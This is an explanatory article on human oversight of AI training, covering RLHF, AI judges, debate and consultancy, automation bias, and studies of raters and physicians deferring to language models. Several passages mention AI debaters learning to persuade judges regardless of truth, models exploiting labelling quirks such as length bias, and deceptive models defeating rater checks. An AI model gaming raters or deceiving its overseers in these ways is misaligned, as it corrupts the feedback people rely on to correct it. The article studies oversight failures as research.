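# Human-computer interaction research and the oversight of AI models more capable than people

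## What do human raters and judges do in AI training?

Human-computer interaction (HCI) research studies how people work with computers and how to design machines and displays that suit them. Much of the older research concerns people who supervise automatic systems, such as pilots watching an autopilot. AI developers now put large numbers of people in a similar position. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text. Its developers then adjust it using people's judgments of what it writes. A rater reads two answers and picks the better one, or a judge follows an argument and decides who is right. Developers also use these judgments to test finished models.

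A rater is a person who grades or compares a model's outputs. A judge, who may be a person or another model, decides which side of an argument is right or whether an answer is correct. Both are overseers, meaning people or trusted weaker models whose verdicts on an AI's output someone relies on. This works as long as the overseer can tell good output from bad, but on a growing number of tasks the model can draw on more knowledge than the person checking it.

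### From one rater's choice to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. After that, the contractors mostly compared answers the model had produced.

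Suppose a customer asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. The model writes four to nine answers, and a contractor ranks them from best to worst. Each ranking shows which answer the contractor preferred in every pair, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The team collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and produces a single number, r(x, y). The difference between two answers' numbers gives the predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B:

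P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean that the rater is equally likely to pick either answer. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the rater picks the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

In the last step the language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person reads these answers as they go by. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score, so that the model in effect pursued

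r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π is the probability the model in training gives the answer, π₀ is the probability the same model gave it before this step began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages the model from producing text that scores well only because it is unlike anything the reward model was trained on.

The contractor's opinion therefore reaches the language model only as a prediction. If one contractor clicks the wrong button, thousands of other comparisons dilute the mistake. But if most raters lean the same way for a bad reason, the error looks the same in the data as a genuine preference. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, gives the example that reward models tend to favour longer answers. Raters may have been rewarding informative answers, which happen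 to be long, or tired raters may have used length as a shortcut. The reward model learns the correlation in either case.

Raters also often disagree. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, where coin flips would have given 50%. The training still had a large effect, as contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had already called it "perilous" to grade a model with the people who trained it, since training rewards a model for exploiting quirks of the labelling process. Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed this risk by hiring a separate group who had produced no training data, and that group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This check rules out a model fitted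 to the tastes of 40 individuals, but it could not reveal an error that both groups shared.

### Where AI judges replace people, and where people remain

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge supplies the verdicts, and the rest of the pipeline stays much the same. The method goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They wanted an assistant that was harmless without being evasive, and they used no human labels for harm. Instead, people wrote a list of about ten principles in plain language, which the team called a constitution.

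Training began with a model designed to help with any request. Given a harmful prompt, the model answered, criticised its answer against a principle, and rewrote it. The team then trained the model on the rewritten answers. Next, the model produced pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and an AI judge was asked, as a multiple-choice question, which answer in each pair better followed a principle. The team trained a reward model on these choices and on human judgements of helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to assistants trained on human labels for harmfulness.

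In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods on three text-generation tasks, and people preferred the results at similar rates. They also tried using the AI judge's scores directly during training, without a reward model, and this worked better than their standard version of RLAIF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person prefers A to B with the probability that an AI does. How well RLAIF works therefore depends on how closely those probabilities match and on what training does with the difference.

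That gap varies from judge to judge. Developers now often give the AI judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question, and have it score each answer against it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five AI judges using rubrics on medical and scientific questions and found that changing the judge substantially changed the quality of the trained model. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best single judge.

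People have moved to other parts of the process, such as writing the rules. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) observes that they write some of their own preferences into those rules. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new and much longer constitution, which Claude uses to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses. People also supply the standard against which developers check AI judges. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) measured AI judges by their agreement with human scores, and traced some of their failures to judges drifting from what the rubric's writers meant. People still judge some outputs directly. For Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic reports using crowd workers to choose between outputs, evaluate safety and do adversarial testing, which means trying to provoke bad behaviour.

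The human role can become quite small. In *Rubricon* (2026), an AI system wrote the rubrics for training a small model. Human experts wrote the rubrics for testing the result on tasks held back from training, but another AI model, not a person, used them to grade the answers. When people make fewer judgments, each one matters more, because a badly worded principle can affect every comparison made under it, whereas a careless rater spoils a few.

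### When the rater cannot tell

AI judges make verdicts cheaper, but the people in charge still need a way to know whether a verdict is right when the work is beyond their own abilities. In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gives the example of a rater who reads a program written by a model and cannot tell whether it will run or what it will do.

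A rater might compare two programs for merging the patient lists of two hospitals. Both are tidy, but one treats any two patients with the same name and birth date as a single person. A rater who cannot trace the logic will choose on other grounds, perhaps the clearer comments. If the faulty program has the clearer comments, the reward model learns to score clear comments highly. Where a computer can check the result, developers can reward correct results directly, without a rater. But the check will catch this fault only if someone thinks to test two patients who share a name and birth date, and for a contract or a medical plan there may be nothing to run.

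Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI on tasks where unaided people cannot reliably evaluate the output. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. Google DeepMind calls it amplified oversight, and Shah and colleagues set the target that feedback should be as good as a person could give if they understood all the reasons behind the AI's output and had unlimited time to reflect on the decision. No method meets that standard today. The proposed methods all break a question the overseer cannot answer into smaller ones the overseer can.

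Rater assistance gives the human rater an AI helper. Shah and colleagues describe a model that drafts legal contracts several thousand pages long. An expert lawyer would need a very long time to verify one, but a second AI trained to find flaws can point to a few suspect lines that the lawyer can judge quickly. The assistant may also look up evidence or answer the rater's questions. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) adds hybridization, which divides the work by sending each item to the AI or a person, whichever is expected to be more accurate on it. Assistance can fail when a rater who could not check the contract also cannot check the AI's criticism of it, and accepts the criticism anyway.

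*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method in which two AIs take turns making short statements for opposing answers, and a human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one side can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the example of two AIs debating where someone should go on holiday. The AI recommending Alaska objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge then only has to decide whether two weeks is soon enough, rather than compare everything about the two destinations. By analogy with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, debate with perfect play could let a judge with limited time settle any problem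 in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Judging answers directly covers only the class NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof short enough to check. The analogy holds only if exposing a lie is easier than defending one.

Consultancy is the comparison condition for debate, and it shows what the opponent adds. A single AI argues for one answer, and the judge may question it before deciding. Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, with the consultant assigned the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believes such a consultant is right exactly half the time, which makes it an easy baseline to beat, as Kenton and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They also tested open consultancy,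 in which the consultant picks its own side, so a trusting judge does as well as the consultant. Consultancy is closer to ordinary chatbot use than debate is, since, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is already in a consultancy. It also exposes the judge to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough regard for contrary evidence.

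### Why this became a question about people

All of these methods end with a person making a judgment. Irving and Askell argued in 2019 that training rewards debaters only for winning, so debaters will learn to say whatever persuades the judge, true or not. If the judge follows good arguments and gives up a prejudice once someone points it out, honesty should win. If the judge welcomes misleading evidence for what they already believe, the best strategy may be to supply it. On this view, debate amplifies the judge's strengths and weaknesses. They suggest that debate may work only when the judge's ability is above some threshold, though they call this only an intuition. Finding out whether people are above that threshold would require studying people, because advances in machine learning cannot settle it.

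"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" proposed starting experiments at once without AI. Language models in 2019 could not hold a serious debate, so people would play the debaters. This adapts the "Wizard of Oz" technique from HCI, in which a hidden person plays the part of a machine that has not been built yet, but here the substitution would be open. Such experiments could test how well people judge by default, whether good judges can be identified or trained, whether skill in judging one subject carries over to another, and whether groups judge better than individuals.

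In an informal trial, two people who knew theoretical computer science debated a technical question in front of a lay judge, and one of them was lying. The judge believed the liar because of a simple misunderstanding of the question. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding, since the judge had hardly spoken. In a second debate, on a different question, the judge could interrupt throughout, and every judge who read the transcript identified the liar. Two debates are weak evidence, but letting the judge interrupt, which is a change to the interface, seemed to help.

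Irving and Askell acknowledged two difficulties with testing debate on people. An experimenter has to know the right answer to score the judge, but debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. The results are also informative only if the debaters are skilled, because honesty will look like a winning strategy if the human debaters are bad at lying, and a trained AI may be good at it.

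By 2025, Shah and colleagues had explicitly described assisting raters as an HCI problem with a large body of research to draw on. AISI's agenda treats human error as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules under which imperfect or self-interested participants still produce a good outcome. It assumes that raters have limited attention, biases and moral blind spots, and that the model has more expertise in the task than they or any AI assistants they have. The aim is to collect and combine the raters' verdicts so that training on them still produces a good model.

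AISI's suggestions include giving more weight to confident raters, letting raters discuss a case before they vote, giving them more time, and pooling many opinions. Systematic error is the hard part, because pooling can amplify it. If eleven raters judge independently and are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 75% of the time. If a misleading answer lowers each rater's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only about 25% of the time, and adding more raters lowers that further. The agenda also assumes that every output has a true quality that someone could in theory discover, which is easier to accept for the hospital program than for a question of ethics.

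AISI also wants researchers to run oversight protocols with human participants, who would stand in for AIs where the models are not yet capable enough. But people can't stand in for AIs in every respect. In early trials at OpenAI, debaters could win by using ambiguous language. The proposed fix was cross-examination, which puts a question to a copy of the debater from an earlier point in the debate. Human debaters can't be rewound this way because they remember what they have said since.

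## How do people err when a machine advises them?

Psychologists studied automation bias well before language models existed. Much of their work concerned aviation, where a pilot has an automated aid and instruments that can contradict it. In the classic experiments, the researchers know the right answer on every trial and decide in advance when the machine will be wrong, so they can count how often people err by relying on it.

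### Errors of omission and commission

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without an automated aid. Skitka's report to NASA on this research, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students each sat at a screen split into four parts. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. For half the students, the fourth part of the screen held the aid, which monitored the system, announced these events and recommended a response.

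Each student faced 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. The experimenters told students in the aided group that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Anyone who checked the instruments could have got every event right.

An error of omission is missing an event because the aid did not announce it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). An error of commission is following the aid when other available evidence contradicts it. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six.

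Even so, the aid helped overall. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it, because it was right often enough to prevent more errors than it caused. A pilot might accept the errors it caused in return for fewer errors overall, but those errors are a bigger problem for an overseer, who is there mainly to catch the cases the machine gets wrong.

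The students estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so their errors did not come from believing it was infallible. Those who felt they could hand responsibility to the aid made more errors of both kinds, though they reported this feeling only afterwards.

Skitka then tested some remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member had no measurable effect on either kind of error. Displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction made no difference either, nor did telling students that they must verify. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance reduced errors of commission from 3.84 out of six under the ordinary training to 2.59, but errors of omission stayed about the same.

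### Why expertise and instructions are not enough

A student who follows a wrong instruction may have seen the gauge and decided to believe the computer, or may never have looked at it. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios about an aircraft, a car and a nuclear power plant, in which the computer and the gauges disagreed and the text stated how reliable each was. Participants tended to choose the more reliable source, although in the car and power plant scenarios they also leaned towards whichever source recommended doing something. They showed no general preference for the computer when both sources were equally easy to see, which suggests that many students in the flight task had not looked at the gauges.

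*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experimental literature, offers a general explanation based on attention. Complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than it needs, and it appears mainly when other tasks compete for the person's attention. The review treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same process, in which a busy person shifts attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling. This does no harm while the machine works, and each uneventful stretch encourages the person to check less. When the machine fails, the person is looking elsewhere, or glances at the right gauge without taking in the reading. Fatigue from a long watch can add to the problem but isn't required, since Skitka's unaided students sat through equally long sessions and missed almost nothing.

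This helps explain why the review found both effects in experts as well as novices. Experts know what a gauge reading means, but that knowledge helps only if they look at the gauge. Practice with a reliable machine may even teach people that checking is wasted effort. People told to verify everything must use attention they also need for other work, and in the flight task about 94% of the aid's instructions were correct anyway.

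Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's results support a slightly weaker claim. The warning about errors reduced one kind of error, but students who received it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

### The pull of the first number

Advice can also distort people's judgment when they are paying attention to it. One way this happens is anchoring, where people's judgments shift towards the first value or answer they see. In the classic demonstration, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who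 saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

It is a mistake to move an estimate about the United Nations towards a number from a wheel of fortune, because that number carries no information about the question. An algorithm's number usually does, so its influence is harder to judge. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 people recruited online to assess 25 criminal defendants each. Participants estimated the chance that a defendant, if released before trial, would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. The profiles came from real court records, so the researchers knew what had happened. Some participants, chosen at random, saw an algorithm's estimate alongside the profile before giving their own.

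To measure the algorithm's influence on the estimates for a defendant, Green and Chen used

I = (t − c) / (r − c)

where r is the algorithm's estimate, t is the average estimate from people who saw it, and c is the average from people who did not. If people without the algorithm say 30%, the algorithm says 50%, and people who see its number say 42%, the influence is 0.6. An influence of 0 means that people ignored the number, and 1 means that they adopted it. The average was 0.61, so people gave the algorithm more weight than their own judgment. In 41% of cases their estimate matched the algorithm's exactly.

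Green and Chen scored each estimate as 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the defendant was arrested again or missed court and 0 otherwise. People averaged 0.756 without the algorithm and 0.786 with it, but the algorithm alone averaged 0.807, so on average they would have done better to follow it more closely. They also lacked a sense of when to follow it. Their ratings of the algorithm's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on the cases they saw, and participants who were more confident in their own estimates tended to score worse.

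A larger study, Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested whether it matters when people see the algorithm's number. One group made an estimate, saw the number, and then revised. This group scored higher than people who saw the number at once, by 0.782 to 0.774 on defendants and 0.813 to 0.802 on a second task about loans. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite this result as evidence of anchoring, but learning from the algorithm could also explain it. The group's first estimates, made before they saw the number for that case, were already better than those of people who never saw the algorithm. Green and Chen concluded that seeing its answers on earlier cases had trained them. Another group found the number already filled in on the form, which should have made it a stronger anchor, yet their scores did not differ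 significantly from those of people who only saw it displayed.

Confirmation bias is a separate error, in which people favour evidence that fits what they already believe, whatever its source. It does not explain why a student misses an unannounced gauge event, since the student has no belief to protect, but it can lead someone with a firm opinion to reject correct advice. The two errors can also combine. In the first Green and Chen study, when the algorithm's estimate was higher than people's own would have been, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. When its estimate was lower, its influence was about the same for both. One plausible reading is that people accepted a warning more readily when it matched a stereotype they already held. Designs that ask people to answer before they see the advice make them less likely to start from the machine's answer, but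 also give them an opinion to defend.

### Making people think, and giving them reasons

Answering first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick decision and pushes the person to think it through. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve this purpose. Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI recommended swaps and gave reasons. The researchers set it to identify the right ingredient 75% of the time and to recommend replacing a different one the rest of the time.

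In the forcing designs, people answered before seeing the advice, clicked a button if they wanted to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it to appear. In the simple designs they saw the recommendation and its explanation immediately, in one case with a statement of the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The results for picking the right ingredient to remove were:

| Design | Correct on all questions | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
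|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Simple explanation | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the number of correct answers when the AI was wrong. But people with no AI did much better on those questions, so forcing removed only part of the harm. Forcing also did not significantly change accuracy across all questions. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first is better than waiting.

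People rated the forcing designs as slightly more complex than the simple ones, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. They also reported slightly less trust in the AI and less desire to use the system often, but these differences were not statistically significant. More worryingly, people who trusted the AI more and liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A developer who chose an interface by asking users which one they preferred could easily end up with the one where users miss more of the AI's errors.

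Forcing also helped some participants more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured participants' need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Forcing helped both high and low scorers notice that the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, but only the high scorers became significantly better at the whole task, which included finding the best replacement.

Explanations are a less intrusive remedy, and in principle a person could use them to spot bad reasoning. Many earlier experiments had found that people decide better when an AI explains its advice. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that when the AI is more accurate than the person, explanations can look useful just by persuading people to defer to it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but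 the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

Bansal and colleagues selected questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person, so that people would gain little by always agreeing with it. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. On all three tasks, people working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, a result called complementarity. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy beyond displaying the AI's confidence. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, so the gains when it was right roughly cancelled the losses when it was wrong.

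A pilot experiment suggests how this happens. Three groups of 50 people each judged 50 beer reviews. One group saw the AI's verdict and its confidence, while the other two also saw highlighted words from the review. Highlighting only the words that supported the verdict slightly improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. A reader could stop at a highlighted opening sentence and miss a complaint at the end. The effect was weaker when the highlighting also covered words that supported the opposite verdict. Bansal and colleagues then tried highlighting words for both verdicts only when the AI was unsure, but this did not significantly improve accuracy over the other explanations.

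Better machines make fewer errors, but people may still respond to the remaining ones in the same way. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians examined knee scans for torn ligaments. AI assistance raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, yet the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the abilities of general-purpose AI as "jagged", because leading systems succeed at some difficult tasks but fail at some simpler ones, such as counting the objects in an image. This makes it harder for people to know what to check, since someone who has watched a model solve a hard problem has little reason to expect a mistake on an easy one.

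## Do raters defer to the language model they are checking?

In most of the classic experiments, people did their own task with a machine's help. A rater's task is to look for the machine's mistakes, so raters might be harder to mislead. Unlike a gauge, a language model can also answer questions and defend its conclusions. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people judged a model's answers on subjects they knew little about.

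### Questioning a model that is usually right

For Study 1, the researchers recruited 192 people online and gave each one four questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model was GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. When the researchers asked it the questions directly, it got exactly three of each person's four right. Participants knew only that it was usually but not always right.

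Participants gave a probability for each answer, questioned the model, typically for about seven minutes, and then gave a new probability. They could not look anything up elsewhere. The researchers offered tips for exposing the model's errors, such as resetting the conversation and asking again, because the model tended not to contradict itself. Half the participants, chosen at random, first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer.

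People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have done significantly better, at 75%, by copying the model's direct answers. Participants who had read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, but the arguments had no significant effect on accuracy overall. Telling half the participants about a £6 bonus for effective questioning made no measurable difference.

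The overall score hides what happened when the model was wrong. Each participant faced one such question, which makes 192 in all, and on 72 of these the participant ended up with the right answer. The other figures follow from that count and the overall score:

| | Model right | Model wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always copying the model | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Study 1 participants | 82% | 38% | 71% |

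Participants caught some of the model's errors but got about 100 questions wrong that the model had got right. That tradeoff is bad for someone who just wants the answer, but a developer might accept it if a second check could recover the correct answers that raters had rejected.

The 72 successes also overstate how well the participants did. Recchia and colleagues read the transcripts and found that in 20 of them the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation, despite getting the question wrong earlier. Another 12 successes did not come from questioning the model. In four of those, for instance, people seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant. In the remaining 40, participants had got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or both. Questioning therefore exposed about one error in five. Looking for contradictions would also fail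 against a model that was consistently mistaken or skilled at deception.

Reading both arguments did make people more cautious. On average, someone who started at 50% confidence in the model's answer would have moved to about 74% after reading them, compared with 83% without them. In an exploratory analysis, participants who read the arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong. But the arguments did not significantly improve people's ability to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, so they may only have made people doubt both more. These participants' probability estimates were also less accurate overall, because the model was right three times out of four and confidence in it was usually justified.

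### Why deference is reasonable and still fails

A rater who knows only that the model is right 75% of the time should start with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of any answer it gives. Evidence then changes those odds according to Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the answer is right) / P(evidence if the answer is wrong)

Rejecting the answer is justified only if the evidence is more than three times as likely when the answer is wrong as when it is right. A hunch from someone who is right 55% of the time is much weaker than that. When the hunch goes against the model, it divides the odds that the model is right by 55/45, or about 1.2, and the model is still right 71% of the time (assuming the person's mistakes are unrelated to the model's). Such a person will be right most often by always accepting the model's answer.

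As models improve, raters need stronger evidence to reject an answer. Before a rater checks an answer, the odds that it is correct are 19 to 1 if the model is right 95% of the time, and 99 to 1 if it is right 99% of the time. Overcoming such odds takes very strong evidence, and the few errors that remain may be the hardest to find evidence against.

A rater who reasons this way handles the probabilities correctly, but the developer learns nothing new from their verdicts, and training on those verdicts rewards the wrong answers along with the right ones. The rater would still score 75% on an accuracy test and look better than the participants in Study 1.

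Recchia and colleagues told everyone that the model was usually right, so the experiment cannot show how much of the deference came from being told. Withholding a model's record might not reduce deference much, since people evaluating a leading model will probably assume that it is good. The researchers warn that an evaluator who merely guesses what the model would say may start out biased towards it. Someone judging whether a powerful model is trustworthy could be influenced by its competence at other things.

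### What twenty minutes of research did

Participants in Study 1 had little time and no outside sources, but those in Study 2 had more time and could look things up. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK who had already completed a small version of the task, and gave each 48 questions over several weeks. GPT-4 wrote a long answer to each question, and 12 of the 48 answers reached the wrong conclusion. Participants stated their confidence before seeing the answer, after reading it, and after about 20 minutes of searching the web without AI tools.

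Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. One item was to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" from two options that differed by a single word. GPT-4's first suggestion was to look up exactly what that word meant.

The guidance did not make people more accurate. Those who had it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, while copying GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%. The guidance also made no significant difference on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. Among the first 67 participants, those with guidance did slightly but significantly worse. This gap disappeared among the other 39, who worked under revised instructions and earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

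Ten more people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two scored only 50% and 58%. People who copy the same answers get the same score, so widespread deference would produce a narrow spread like the one among the 106. But the group without AI answers was small, and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random.

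On average, research roughly doubled the odds that participants gave to the correct answer, and it raised their confidence in GPT-4's right answers more than in its wrong ones. But confidence in the wrong answers also rose when it should have fallen, even among participants who earned a bonus for accuracy.

In the paper Recchia and colleagues published in 2026, many participants explained that they had become more confident because they found nothing that contradicted the model. One person, struggling with a legal question, leaned towards the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct". Another researched each of the suggested questions and took the match between the findings and GPT-4's answer as a sign that the answer was right. But experts who reviewed the suggested questions for the 12 wrong answers judged only 39% of them likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.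 Among the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, they judged 55% likely to do so. A long answer can contain many true statements and one fatal mistake, so a diligent reader could confirm most of its details without checking the faulty step.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias. Some of it may have been reasonable, because failing to find a contradiction is evidence for an answer if a search would probably have found one had the answer been wrong. These searches would often have missed one, so they justified only a small increase. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 failed on questions where the material online misleads everyone, but only ten people worked without AI, too few to test this. Recchia and colleagues say that their results cover only simple methods and provide little evidence about the prospects of scalable oversight in general.

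### When suggestions become the answer key

Legal and medical questions usually have answers that an expert can supply in advance. For many other rating tasks, such as deciding what theme a passage expresses, the reference answer is whatever a group of people decide. If those people see a model's suggestion and defer to it, they change the reference answer.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 crowdworkers. The workers mainly labelled 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about Covid-19 vaccines, using themes such as "Family & Friends" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw labels proposed by GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or already highlighted on the form.

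The suggestions saved no time. Workers averaged 54 seconds per quote without them and between 66 and 79 seconds with them, although they may have spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task better. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as workers who saw none, so they had not stopped paying attention altogether.

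The workers also took most of GPT-4's suggestions. The majority of workers chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when they couldn't see them, and between 81% and 87%, depending on the format, when they could. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%. Agreement rose because everyone had seen the same suggestions, though researchers often treat agreement between raters as a sign of good data.

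This changed what the data appeared to show about the community. Unassisted workers found four quotes in which people said they based vaccine decisions on data, making data the rarest of the personal motivations. Workers with GPT-4's text suggestions found 19, which tied it for second place. An official planning a vaccination campaign could draw quite different conclusions from the two sets of labels.

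Showing workers GPT-4's suggestions also made the model look more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed labels and wrongly added ones. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the labels of unassisted workers and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions. For one theme, health education and support, its score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, and its scores rose because workers who had seen its suggestions chose labels closer to its own.

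A simple model shows why this is worse than a uniform boost. Suppose that people accept the suggested label outright in a share d of cases and otherwise judge for themselves, agreeing with the model at their usual rate a. The measured agreement is

d + (1 − d)a

With a = 0.4 and d = 0.75 this gives 0.85, close to the overlap Schroeder and colleagues observed. With the same d, a poor model whose labels people would independently choose 10% of the time scores 0.775, and a good model whose labels they would choose 90% of the time scores 0.975. A real gap of 80 percentage points shrinks to 20, which makes it much harder for the developer to tell a good model from a poor one.

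The suggestions may have improved some labels, for instance by reminding workers of a theme they had overlooked. Schroeder and colleagues could not check this because they had no independent standard for such subjective judgments. Even if the labels did improve, they could no longer serve as an independent test of GPT-4. Using a second model as the standard would not have solved the problem. Labels from Llama, an open model made by Meta, matched GPT-4's more closely (an F1 of 0.62) than either model's labels matched those of unassisted people. Developers who check AI judges against human scores need at least some scores from people who have not seen a model's verdict.

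### Does expertise protect?

Crowdworkers labelling unfamiliar conversations have little to set against a model's suggestion. Physicians know their subject and are used to being responsible for decisions. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts also show how they did when the model was right and when it was wrong:

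| | Before seeing the AI's answer | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (644 decisions) | 73% | 90% |
| AI wrong (92 decisions) | 52% | 34% |
| All decisions | 71% | 83% |

The AI was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians, like the lay participants in Study 1, would have scored higher by copying it. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' final answers were right about as rarely as the lay participants' had been, although the questions and models were too different for a direct comparison. Most of the physicians' errors in these cases were not due to deference, since 44 of the 61 wrong final answers came from physicians who had been wrong before they saw the AI's advice. A 2026 trial of an AI aid for pathologists, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, found the same pattern more strongly. Of 93 diagnoses that matched a wrong prediction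 from the aid, 81 had been wrong without it.

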